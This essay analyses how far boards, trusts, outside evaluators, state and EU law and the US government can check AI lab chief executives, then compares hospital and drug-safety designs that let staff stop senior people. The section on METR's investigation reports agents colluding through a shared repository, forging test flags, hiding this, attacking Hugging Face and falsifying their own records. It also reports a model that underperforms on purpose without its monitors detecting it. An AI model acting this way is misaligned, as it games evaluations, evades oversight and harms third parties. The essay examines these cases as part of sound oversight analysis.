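OpenAI made other commitments to the attorneys general. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Zico Kolter, the chair of the SSC, stays off the company's board so that he doesn't also have a duty to run the business. He can still attend the board's meetings, and he receives the same safety information as its directors. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

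The main weakness of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is probably a lack of independent information, because its members are part-time directors who rely heavily on management's briefings. OpenAI's board had the same problem with Altman in 2023, and it had even less power to act short of dismissing him.

Kolter has declined to say whether the SSC has ever halted a release. Even if it never has, it may have influenced releases, because an executive who expects it to object might fix a problem first. Outsiders can't tell a committee with that kind of influence from one that approves everything.

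Altman can't dismiss the SSC's members himself. The Foundation's board appoints them, but he sits on that board, and at the time of the restructuring most of its other members also sat on the company's board. Abolishing the SSC would probably bring OpenAI into conflict with two attorneys general, but it could replace a difficult member with much less public attention.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company by electing directors to its board. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, but a special class of stock gives them votes, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they would eventually elect a majority of the directors. In May 2025, they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

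The trust can't halt a release. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to overrule the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or elect new directors who would. Electing a director takes longer than most launch schedules allow, so the trust is better suited to replacing reckless leadership over a year or two than to stopping it at short notice. There is no public case of the trustees opposing a release.

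Amodei can't remove the trustees, who choose their own successors. But the trust, as Anthropic described it in 2023, included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. By late October 2026, Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, so different people may soon have a say in the trust's future.

Trustees who want Anthropic to stop can also no longer cite a written promise that it would. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including that the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since OpenAI's framework turned out to be a poor fit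 for the first model that reached its highest threshold.

### Labs whose founders control the votes

Meta and xAI have no comparable check. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta through shares with extra voting rights. At the next annual meeting, he could vote out a director who had tried to block a release. Elon Musk controls xAI because he holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which owns it.

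OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman in 2023 because he didn't have the shareholder votes to control it. He returned after about 700 employees signed a letter supporting him. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg over a model, he could vote them out without needing employees' support.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

The best-known outside investigation of a lab is about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how it happened.

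OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent breaks into software and retrieves a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. The test involved tens of thousands of agents. Some of their tasks were impossible because the flaw they had to use could not be exploited.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, and some found a way to leave messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They then looked for ways to hide this, because they wrongly assumed the scoring system would check how they obtained each flag. From 11 July, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and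 METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they reported gaps in the data. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing METR to publish the resulting account, which was detailed and embarrassing.

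But OpenAI also set the investigation's scope. It chose the dates and excluded earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. METR could therefore explain what the agents did, but it had no mandate to ask whether a manager had ignored a warning or cut a security check to save time. An override could have contributed to the break-in without appearing in the report.

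The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate incidents more fully, examining which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

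The more worrying influence was on METR itself. Its researchers disclosed that they had worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and few reviewers in their position would be so open, but they still depend on the goodwill of the labs they criticise.

METR published on 26 August. OpenAI restarted its large training run two days later and released Astra the following week. METR had no say in either decision.

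### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR had less access for its October review of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report on the risks of its models. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it was published without redactions.

The three reviewers agreed with Anthropic that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, those methods gave the correct answer this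 time but may fail on a more capable model.

On 5 November METR published two further assessments, based on extensive non-public data, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

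An auditor ought to bring this kind of disagreement to light, because a lab under commercial pressure has an interest in finding that a model falls just short of a threshold. Readers can't easily judge who is right, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, and METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe them.

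The review appeared 16 weeks after the date it assessed. Even if METR had been certain that the models had crossed the threshold, it could not have made Anthropic act.

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic on a continuing basis, with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

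Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

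OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. All four work on understanding or testing AI models. But their access falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing some of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because an internal model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

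Apollo has six people and four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. The team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that they learn what they are missing by talking to employees. Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed the month before, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. He and his two former colleagues had feared in October that OpenAI would use their dismissal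 to end its work with METR. That didn't happen, but they also feared that evaluators would get much narrower access, and that fear looks justified so far.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but he noted that the company presented the programme as meeting a pledge in an agreement with the White House and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The pilot could still grow into what Altman promised, and the terms of the 2027 assessment will show whether OpenAI intends that.

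Some of the terms are good. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding only because it is unfavourable. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. Most usefully, Transluce can take a dispute directly to the SSC, which will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The SSC can halt a release, and these terms give it a source of information that Altman does not control.

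None of the four evaluators is assigned to examine how OpenAI decides to release a model. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may set its own priorities within that run. If an executive cut a review short, an evaluator studying the model's behaviour might never hear about it. Anthropic's plan is better in this respect, because Amodei wants evaluators to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments as well as how its models behave.

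### Who can send the evaluators home

The labs grant this access and can end it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is weak here because a bank's chief executive can't tell a government supervisor to leave.

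Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published work weakens this objection somewhat, because it has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in detail and disputed the company's judgement about a threshold. But a reader who sees a favourable report still has to trust that these ties didn't influence it.

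A lab that ended an evaluator's access would face some scrutiny. If METR arrived at Anthropic with great publicity in October and was sent away in March, journalists and employees would ask why. This scrutiny protects evaluators best when the public is interested, and the public may have lost interest in two years.

Even if nobody could dismiss the evaluators, they would still need claims they could test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove false. Accountants have settled ways to check whether a company holds the cash it reports, but evaluators have no equally settled way to check a claim that a model's risk is "low". A determined chief executive could therefore treat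 an unfavourable report as one more opinion.

### California and a lab's own rules

California's SB 53 makes some of a lab's promises enforceable. Since January 2026, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has had to publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a new model. A lab that breaks these rules or its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

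A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A chief executive who expects a launch to earn far more could treat the penalty as a cost of doing business, although a public finding that the lab broke a safety law might hurt the lab more than the fine.

SB 53 sets no minimum for what the framework must contain. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A lab can keep its ambitious commitments in one document and its legal ones in another, as OpenAI does. Calvin criticised Anthropic for doing this first, and says its legal document contains nothing binding on the use of models inside the company.

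The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking even the legal document. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied with the law, and pointed to its system cards and the Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models.

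The missing tier makes little practical difference for cyberattacks, because OpenAI publicly rated Astra as Critical under its other framework, and that level's description closely matches tier 3.

The omission matters more for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't rate as a category. OpenAI places a model in tier 2 if it can reliably evade several detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Tier 3 is for models so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI had reported that Astra, when told to try, could underperform on purpose without its monitors detecting it. Assigning a tier would have forced the company to tell the public how serious it considered this ability.

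The complaint is less certain to succeed legally. OpenAI wrote that it uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of the loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory. It could also argue that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them. But if qualifiers like these are a complete defence, the duty to follow its own framework requires little of a lab.

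California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The case may uncover internal messages that no evaluator has been allowed to read, as Musk's lawsuit did for the events of 2023. But the state sued four months after the break-in, when Astra had already been on sale for ten weeks. A lawsuit is more likely to make executives careful about the next release than to stop the current one.

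### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives regulators a more direct power by letting the AI Office require a lab to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A withdrawal would apply only within the EU, but few labs would want to lose that market.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in detail how a lab can meet its duties under the act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, though the act still binds Meta. A lab that signs the safety and security chapter defines in advance how much risk it will accept, commits not to release a model that exceeds that limit, and sends the AI Office a report on each covered model.

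As in California, the lab writes its own definition of acceptable risk, but here the AI Office can demand the evidence and reject the lab's reasoning. A chief executive who loosened the definition to allow a launch would have to defend it to officials the company can't fire. It is unclear whether the office has enough experts to win that argument. It has had these powers for only four months and is not publicly known to have ordered a lab to withdraw a model.

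OpenAI's Irish subsidiary gives the AI Office a European company to hold responsible, but its board adds little independence, because a parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors.

### The US government takes two models off the market

A June 2026 executive order set up a "voluntary framework" for labs to give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

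The withdrawal is the clearest case of an outside body overruling a lab's leadership. It took effect quickly and did not depend on the company's cooperation, and no board, trust or evaluator has done the same.

It is much less clear that the June order was a good check. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders can't compare the decision with a published standard. Anthropic had also clashed with the Defense Department within the past year, which makes it harder to assume that safety was the only motive. A government that can block a model at its own discretion could also press a lab to release one early or remove a safeguard, and the lab's safety reviewers might have no defence against that.

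No chief executive can dismiss a government, but labs can try to change its powers. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin says the bill would have replaced significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a lab's models. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and pointed out that it had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular.

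As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI before it, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the labs, and a chief executive could not remove them.

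## Which hospital and drug-safety designs hold against senior staff?

Most checks on an AI lab's chief executive depend on people the chief executive can dismiss, replace or ignore. Hospitals and drug companies have tried several ways around this problem. The best evidence that any of them makes patients safer comes from a Michigan project that let nurses stop doctors. Committees that monitor drug trials usually can only advise, but they provide the best evidence that any of these designs makes senior people back down.

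Few studies provide evidence both that a design helps patients on average and that it holds against senior staff. Researchers can show that infections fell without recording whether a nurse ever stopped a senior doctor. A well-known refusal can show only that a design worked once.

### Nurses who can stop a doctor

A central line is a thin tube, or catheter, that a doctor inserts into a large vein near the heart. If bacteria get in along the line, they can cause a fatal bloodstream infection. Doctors can prevent many of these infections with simple precautions, such as washing their hands, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine and covering the patient with sterile drapes.

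Peter Pronovost, an intensive care doctor at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, asked nurses to spend a month watching doctors insert central lines. According to Atul Gawande's book *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), the doctors skipped at least one step with more than a third of patients. The hospital's management then authorised nurses to stop any doctor who skipped a step.

Berenholtz (2004) describes the programme in the hospital's surgical intensive care unit. Besides giving nurses this power, the unit trained its staff, put the supplies in one cart, introduced a checklist and asked doctors every day whether each line could come out. Infections fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient has a line in place) in early 1998 to zero in late 2002. They also fell in a comparison unit, from 5.7 to 1.6, so the programme probably didn't cause the whole drop.

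Michigan's hospitals adopted a similar programme in 2004. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported results from 103 intensive care units. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months, and the mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. AHRQ PSNet reports that the improvement persisted in a later follow-up.

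The Michigan study had no control group, because every unit wanted to start and to choose its own date. Later research suggests the effect was real. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a randomised trial elsewhere, in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend, and a comparison of 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 others in the region. In that comparison, deaths in hospital fell in the Michigan group relative to the others, but the decline in deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly between the groups.

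It is much less clear how much the nurses' power contributed, because Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts of the programme separately. They also did not record who inserted the lines, so nurses may have stopped eminent consultants or may mostly have corrected residents. Nurses could use the power only in non-emergencies, which left doctors free to skip steps when a patient needed a line immediately.

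The nurses' power to stop surgeons came from management. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* notes that each Michigan team included a senior manager, such as a hospital executive, alongside a doctor and a nurse. A nurse who stopped a surgeon could therefore appeal to someone the surgeon had to take seriously, but the arrangement would help her much less in a dispute with the executive.

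### Why the English version disappointed

Sociologists working with the programme's leaders later proposed that Michigan succeeded because units felt pressure to keep up with one another, regular meetings built a strong network, and staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve. In their account, the programme also combined several measures, used infection data to discipline units, and relied mostly on persuasion with an occasional threat. *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* describes the popular explanation, that a simple checklist caused the success, as a myth. The sociologists' explanation is plausible, but they developed it after the results were known, so it needed a test elsewhere.

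England's Matching Michigan programme provided a rough comparison. More than 200 intensive care units joined between 2009 and 2011, and adult units ended with 1.48 infections per 1,000 patient-days with a central line. That matched Michigan's rate, but units still waiting to join were improving just as fast.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 17 participating units. One had transformed its practices, five had strengthened work already under way, and 11 had changed little. The recommended procedures had been government policy since 2007, and some staff saw the programme as one more order from above. Units rarely met after their training, so they did not form the kind of network that Michigan had.

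Michigan also asked infection specialists independent of the intensive care units to report the infection rates, whereas England let each unit choose how to collect its data. An independent count makes it harder for a senior doctor to deny that his unit has a problem. The English results suggest that a hospital can't get Michigan's results just by copying its rules, though they don't show that stopping a doctor is useless.

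### Keeping the scalpel out of reach

According to Gawande, nurses at a children's hospital in Columbus, Ohio, made surgeons wait by placing a small metal tent marked "Cleared for Takeoff" over the scalpel when laying out the instruments. The nurses removed it only when the team had finished its checks. Before the change, more than a third of children having their appendix removed did not get the right antibiotic at the right time. After three months 89% did, and after ten months all of them did.

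These before-and-after figures come from one hospital and measure antibiotic use rather than infections or deaths. The tent probably helped most by keeping staff from forgetting the check, since a covered scalpel makes it hard to overlook.

A surgeon could easily lift the tent, but he would have to do it deliberately and in front of the whole team. By contrast, a surgeon who just starts talking about the operation can skip the check without anyone being sure he meant to. It also helped that the designer was a heart surgeon who directed the hospital's surgical administration, so nurses weren't imposing the rule on their own authority.

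Some hospitals use a simpler version, in which the nurse doesn't hand over the scalpel until the time-out is complete. This costs nothing, but it brings back the authority gradient because the nurse has to refuse a surgeon in person.

Better physical blocks remove the dangerous option before a senior person can push for it. For example, a junior doctor under pressure from his senior made the fatal error of injecting vincristine into a patient's spine. A hospital pharmacy can make this very hard to do by supplying the drug in a small infusion bag rather than a syringe. Manufacturers also make spinal needles with connectors that don't fit ordinary syringes. Because the pharmacist who prepared the bag has already put a safeguard in place, the junior doctor doesn't have to win an argument with his senior.

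This protection fails if the old syringes remain in a drawer. It also works only against dangers identified precisely enough to design for. The spinal error is so rare that researchers could hardly run a trial large enough to measure the benefit, but the mechanism is convincing without one.

### Warnings that doctors can dismiss

When a doctor orders a dangerous combination of drugs, the hospital's computer system usually shows a warning. Most warnings are soft stops, which let the doctor continue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

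Clinicians override warnings partly because many of the warnings are unhelpful. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts in outpatient care, and judged about half of the overrides they sampled to be appropriate. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that clinicians especially ignore warnings that seem inconsequential. Doctors who repeatedly dismiss pointless warnings may also dismiss an important one.

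A hard stop is an alert that the prescriber cannot dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-hard stop in a randomised trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding.

The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to the near-hard stop or to standard practice. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* reports that clinicians who met the near-hard stop could not continue without calling the pharmacy, while standard practice was a pop-up that was easy to override. Penn Medicine reports that the clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for either drug, 342 of which triggered an alert.

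| | Near-hard stop | Standard practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Clinician reordered the drug within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |
| Patients whose needed treatment was delayed | 4 | None reported |

After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33), so the effect was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But four patients who needed a drug immediately had to wait for it, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The longest delay was three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's review board ended the trial early, though none of the four patients came to harm.

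Four delays in 194 alerts may be acceptable if the stop prevents enough serious bleeding. The trial mainly measured what clinicians prescribed, so it can't show whether the stop does this. The delays do show that a strict stop needs a quick way to get an exception and someone to watch for harm from the stop itself.

Strom's group also ran a trial of a milder alert, which required clinicians to respond before they could prescribe warfarin with certain painkillers. Clinicians dropped the second drug after 25% of these alerts, compared with 28% of ordinary ones. It therefore seems that making clinicians phone a colleague can change prescribing much more than making them respond to a screen, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two trials involved different drugs.

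Neither result is much evidence about senior doctors. According to a registry record from the University of Pennsylvania, the near-hard-stop trial enrolled residents and nurse practitioners. A consultant who disliked the alert could ask a resident to make the phone call. Hospital managers could also have the alert switched off for everyone, so nobody would need to override it.

### A second team that anyone can call

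A rapid response team is a group of intensive care staff who come to an ordinary ward when a patient is getting worse. A nurse can call the team without first persuading the patient's own doctor.

The largest randomised trial of medical emergency teams, MERIT (2005), compared 12 Australian hospitals that introduced them with 11 that did not. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with teams and 5.9 in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that staff often didn't call the team. They had called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care.

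Later results are more encouraging. Maharaj and colleagues (2015) pooled 29 studies and found about 13% fewer hospital deaths among adults and about a third fewer cardiac arrests. Most of those studies compared hospitals before and after they introduced a team, so some of the improvement may have other causes.

England has extended the idea to patients and their families. Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after hospital staff failed to respond to her family's concerns. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, staff must ask patients every day how they feel. Patients, relatives and staff can also request a rapid review from a different team if nobody is responding to their concerns, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule*.

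NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. Relatives and carers made 72% of them. About a third of all calls (4,336) concerned a patient whose condition was worsening rapidly. Of those, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. In the remaining 1,832, the reviewers gave advice but changed nothing.

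The calls seem to identify patients whom the usual checks miss. Hospitals calculate an early warning score from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score triggers a review. Among deterioration calls from June 2025 onward with a score on record, 81% had a score that would not have triggered a review. More than two-thirds of those calls still led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Some of these patients would probably have received the same treatment a little later, so not every change counts as a rescue.

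Hospital staff made 1,937 of the calls, and 60% of those concerned rapid deterioration, compared with 29% of calls from families. Staff are supposed to call only when nobody is responding to them, so their calls suggest that many clinicians will bypass an unresponsive team when they have a simple way to do it. In NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), Martha's parents see the staff calls as evidence of hierarchy and of "some doctors' resistance to being challenged". They may be right, but the published figures don't include the rank of the caller or of the doctor who hadn't acted, so a consultant worried about a slow junior would count the same as a nurse worried about a consultant.

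Use of the scheme is growing quickly. By July 2026 it had received more than 19,000 calls, with a record 1,678 that month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The NHS plans to extend it to every accident and emergency department by March 2028. In a pilot at seven hospital trusts, emergency departments received 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff.

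Even so, hospitals received fewer than one call per 1,000 admissions in March 2026. A 2025 survey found that only 32% of the public knew about the scheme. Patients who are isolated or don't speak English well also find it harder to use.

Heavy use can also cause problems for a review service. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse describes a similar local service that used to get five to ten calls a month, mostly from relatives with genuine concerns that a patient was getting worse. Now the team also gets calls about waiting times and other complaints. If this continues, reviewers could become slower to respond to calls about patients who are getting worse.

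The second team also gives an opinion rather than a ruling, so the patient's consultant may still disagree with it. It is not yet known whether the scheme reduces deterioration overall. NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* has begun to examine this.

### Someone else must release the medicine

Drug regulators give people outside the production department the power to release a product. In the European Union, a manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, who certifies every batch of medicine before it goes on sale. EU law sets the education and experience this person must have, and the manufacturer's licence names them. A company that sells a batch without the certificate breaks the law, even if a senior executive ordered the sale.

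Authorities can also suspend a Qualified Person who fails in these duties, and some countries add professional discipline. A refusal is easier to explain to an impatient manager when signing could end the Qualified Person's career.

EU rules let the Qualified Person certify a batch despite an unexpected manufacturing problem if the batch meets its registered specifications and someone has properly investigated the problem and its effect on the product. The factory manager can supply evidence for this exception but can't grant it.

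American rules give similar power to a quality control unit, which can approve or reject every batch without the production department's consent. But the power belongs to a unit rather than to a named person with a legally defined qualification, so individual responsibility is less clear.

In both systems the company chooses and pays the people who can refuse. GlaxoSmithKline's factory at Cidra, Puerto Rico, shows how this can go wrong. In 2002, after US inspectors found problems there, the company sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager, to help fix them. By her account, she found serious faults, including different drugs mixed in the same bottles, and recommended that the factory stop shipping. Managers kept it running, and the company dismissed her in 2003.

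Eckard sued under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. In 2010 a GlaxoSmithKline subsidiary pleaded guilty to distributing adulterated drugs from the factory, and the company paid $750 million in criminal and civil penalties. Eckard received about $96 million. She worked for the wider company and did not run the factory's quality unit, which had the legal power to reject the batches. Either the unit approved drugs it should have stopped, or the factory shipped them without proper approval. In both cases, the penalties came years after patients could have taken the drugs.

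There is no good comparison of drug safety with and without these arrangements, because regulators could hardly exempt some manufacturers as an experiment. The public also rarely hears about refusals, such as when a Qualified Person rejects a batch and the company destroys it.

### Committees that watch a drug trial

In a large drug trial, patients and doctors usually don't know who is taking the new drug. The sponsor, which is the company or other organization paying for the trial, doesn't see the results for each group. An independent data monitoring committee, typically made up of doctors and a statistician, reviews those results during the trial. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the sponsor normally decides.

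A monitoring committee's power to advise is formally weaker than a Qualified Person's power, but companies have followed such advice even when it cost them a lot of money. In late November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that the cholesterol drug torcetrapib could be one of the most important developments of a generation. Within days, the committee monitoring its trial of 15,000 patients reported that 82 people taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, but it immediately ended the trial and abandoned the drug.

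Once he knew the figures, Kindler might have stopped the trial for the patients' sake even without a committee. But because of the committee, he didn't have to rely on his own staff to discover the deaths and report bad news about the company's main hope. It was also hard for him to refuse, because if Pfizer had continued and more patients had died, regulators, hospitals and the patients' lawyers could have cited the committee's recommendation.

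AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trial shows why it matters whether a monitoring committee can report concerns outside the company. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective in its US trial. The committee told both the company and a US government research institute that the announcement might have relied on outdated data. The institute made the concern public within a day, and on 25 March AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%. The correction was small, but it might have come later, or not at all, if the committee could have written only to the company.

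Monitoring committees can still make poor decisions. In 1999 the committee for a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx saw more deaths and heart problems among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older drug. It let the trial continue. NPR reported in 2006 that the committee's chair had held shares in Merck. The members may have made the same decision without that conflict, because the older drug could have been protecting patients' hearts. But outsiders who learn about the shares have less reason to trust the decision. Sponsors also usually choose and pay the members. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial confirmed the heart risk.

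### Ranking the evidence

The ranking depends heavily on whether the goal is better patient outcomes or resistance to senior staff. In the table, 1 marks the best evidence.

| Design | Better outcomes | Resistance to senior people |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop, backed by management | 1: large fall in infections, supported by later controlled studies of the whole programme | 3: nurses could stop doctors, but nobody recorded the doctors' rank |
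| A second team that anyone can call | 2: no clear benefit in the main trial, but fewer deaths in pooled studies | 2: nearly 2,000 staff calls in England, ranks unknown |
| Data monitoring committees | 3: clear benefit in individual trials, no general comparison | 1: companies have followed costly or embarrassing advice |
| Hard stops in prescribing | 4: a randomised trial changed prescribing, but treatment was late for four patients | 6: the trial enrolled residents and nurse practitioners |
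| Physical blocks | 5: one hospital's figures on antibiotics | 4: surgeons at that hospital waited for the check |
| Separate authority to release medicines | 6: no comparison with companies that lack it | 5: clear legal power, but few public refusals and at least one serious failure |

The second ranking rests on much weaker evidence than the first. Monitoring committees rank at the top because of a few famous trials, but sponsors may have quietly ignored their committees in other trials. Separate release authority ranks low mainly because its successes stay private. It could well protect better than the metal tent, since a surgeon can lift the tent in a second, while an executive who wants to ship an uncertified batch has to get other people to break the law with him.

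## Which of these designs would work inside an AI lab?

No lab is publicly known to have every safeguard it would need to prevent its chief executive from overriding its safety processes. Anthropic has adopted several of these safeguards, and most of the rest would cost little money.

### How far the hospital comparison holds

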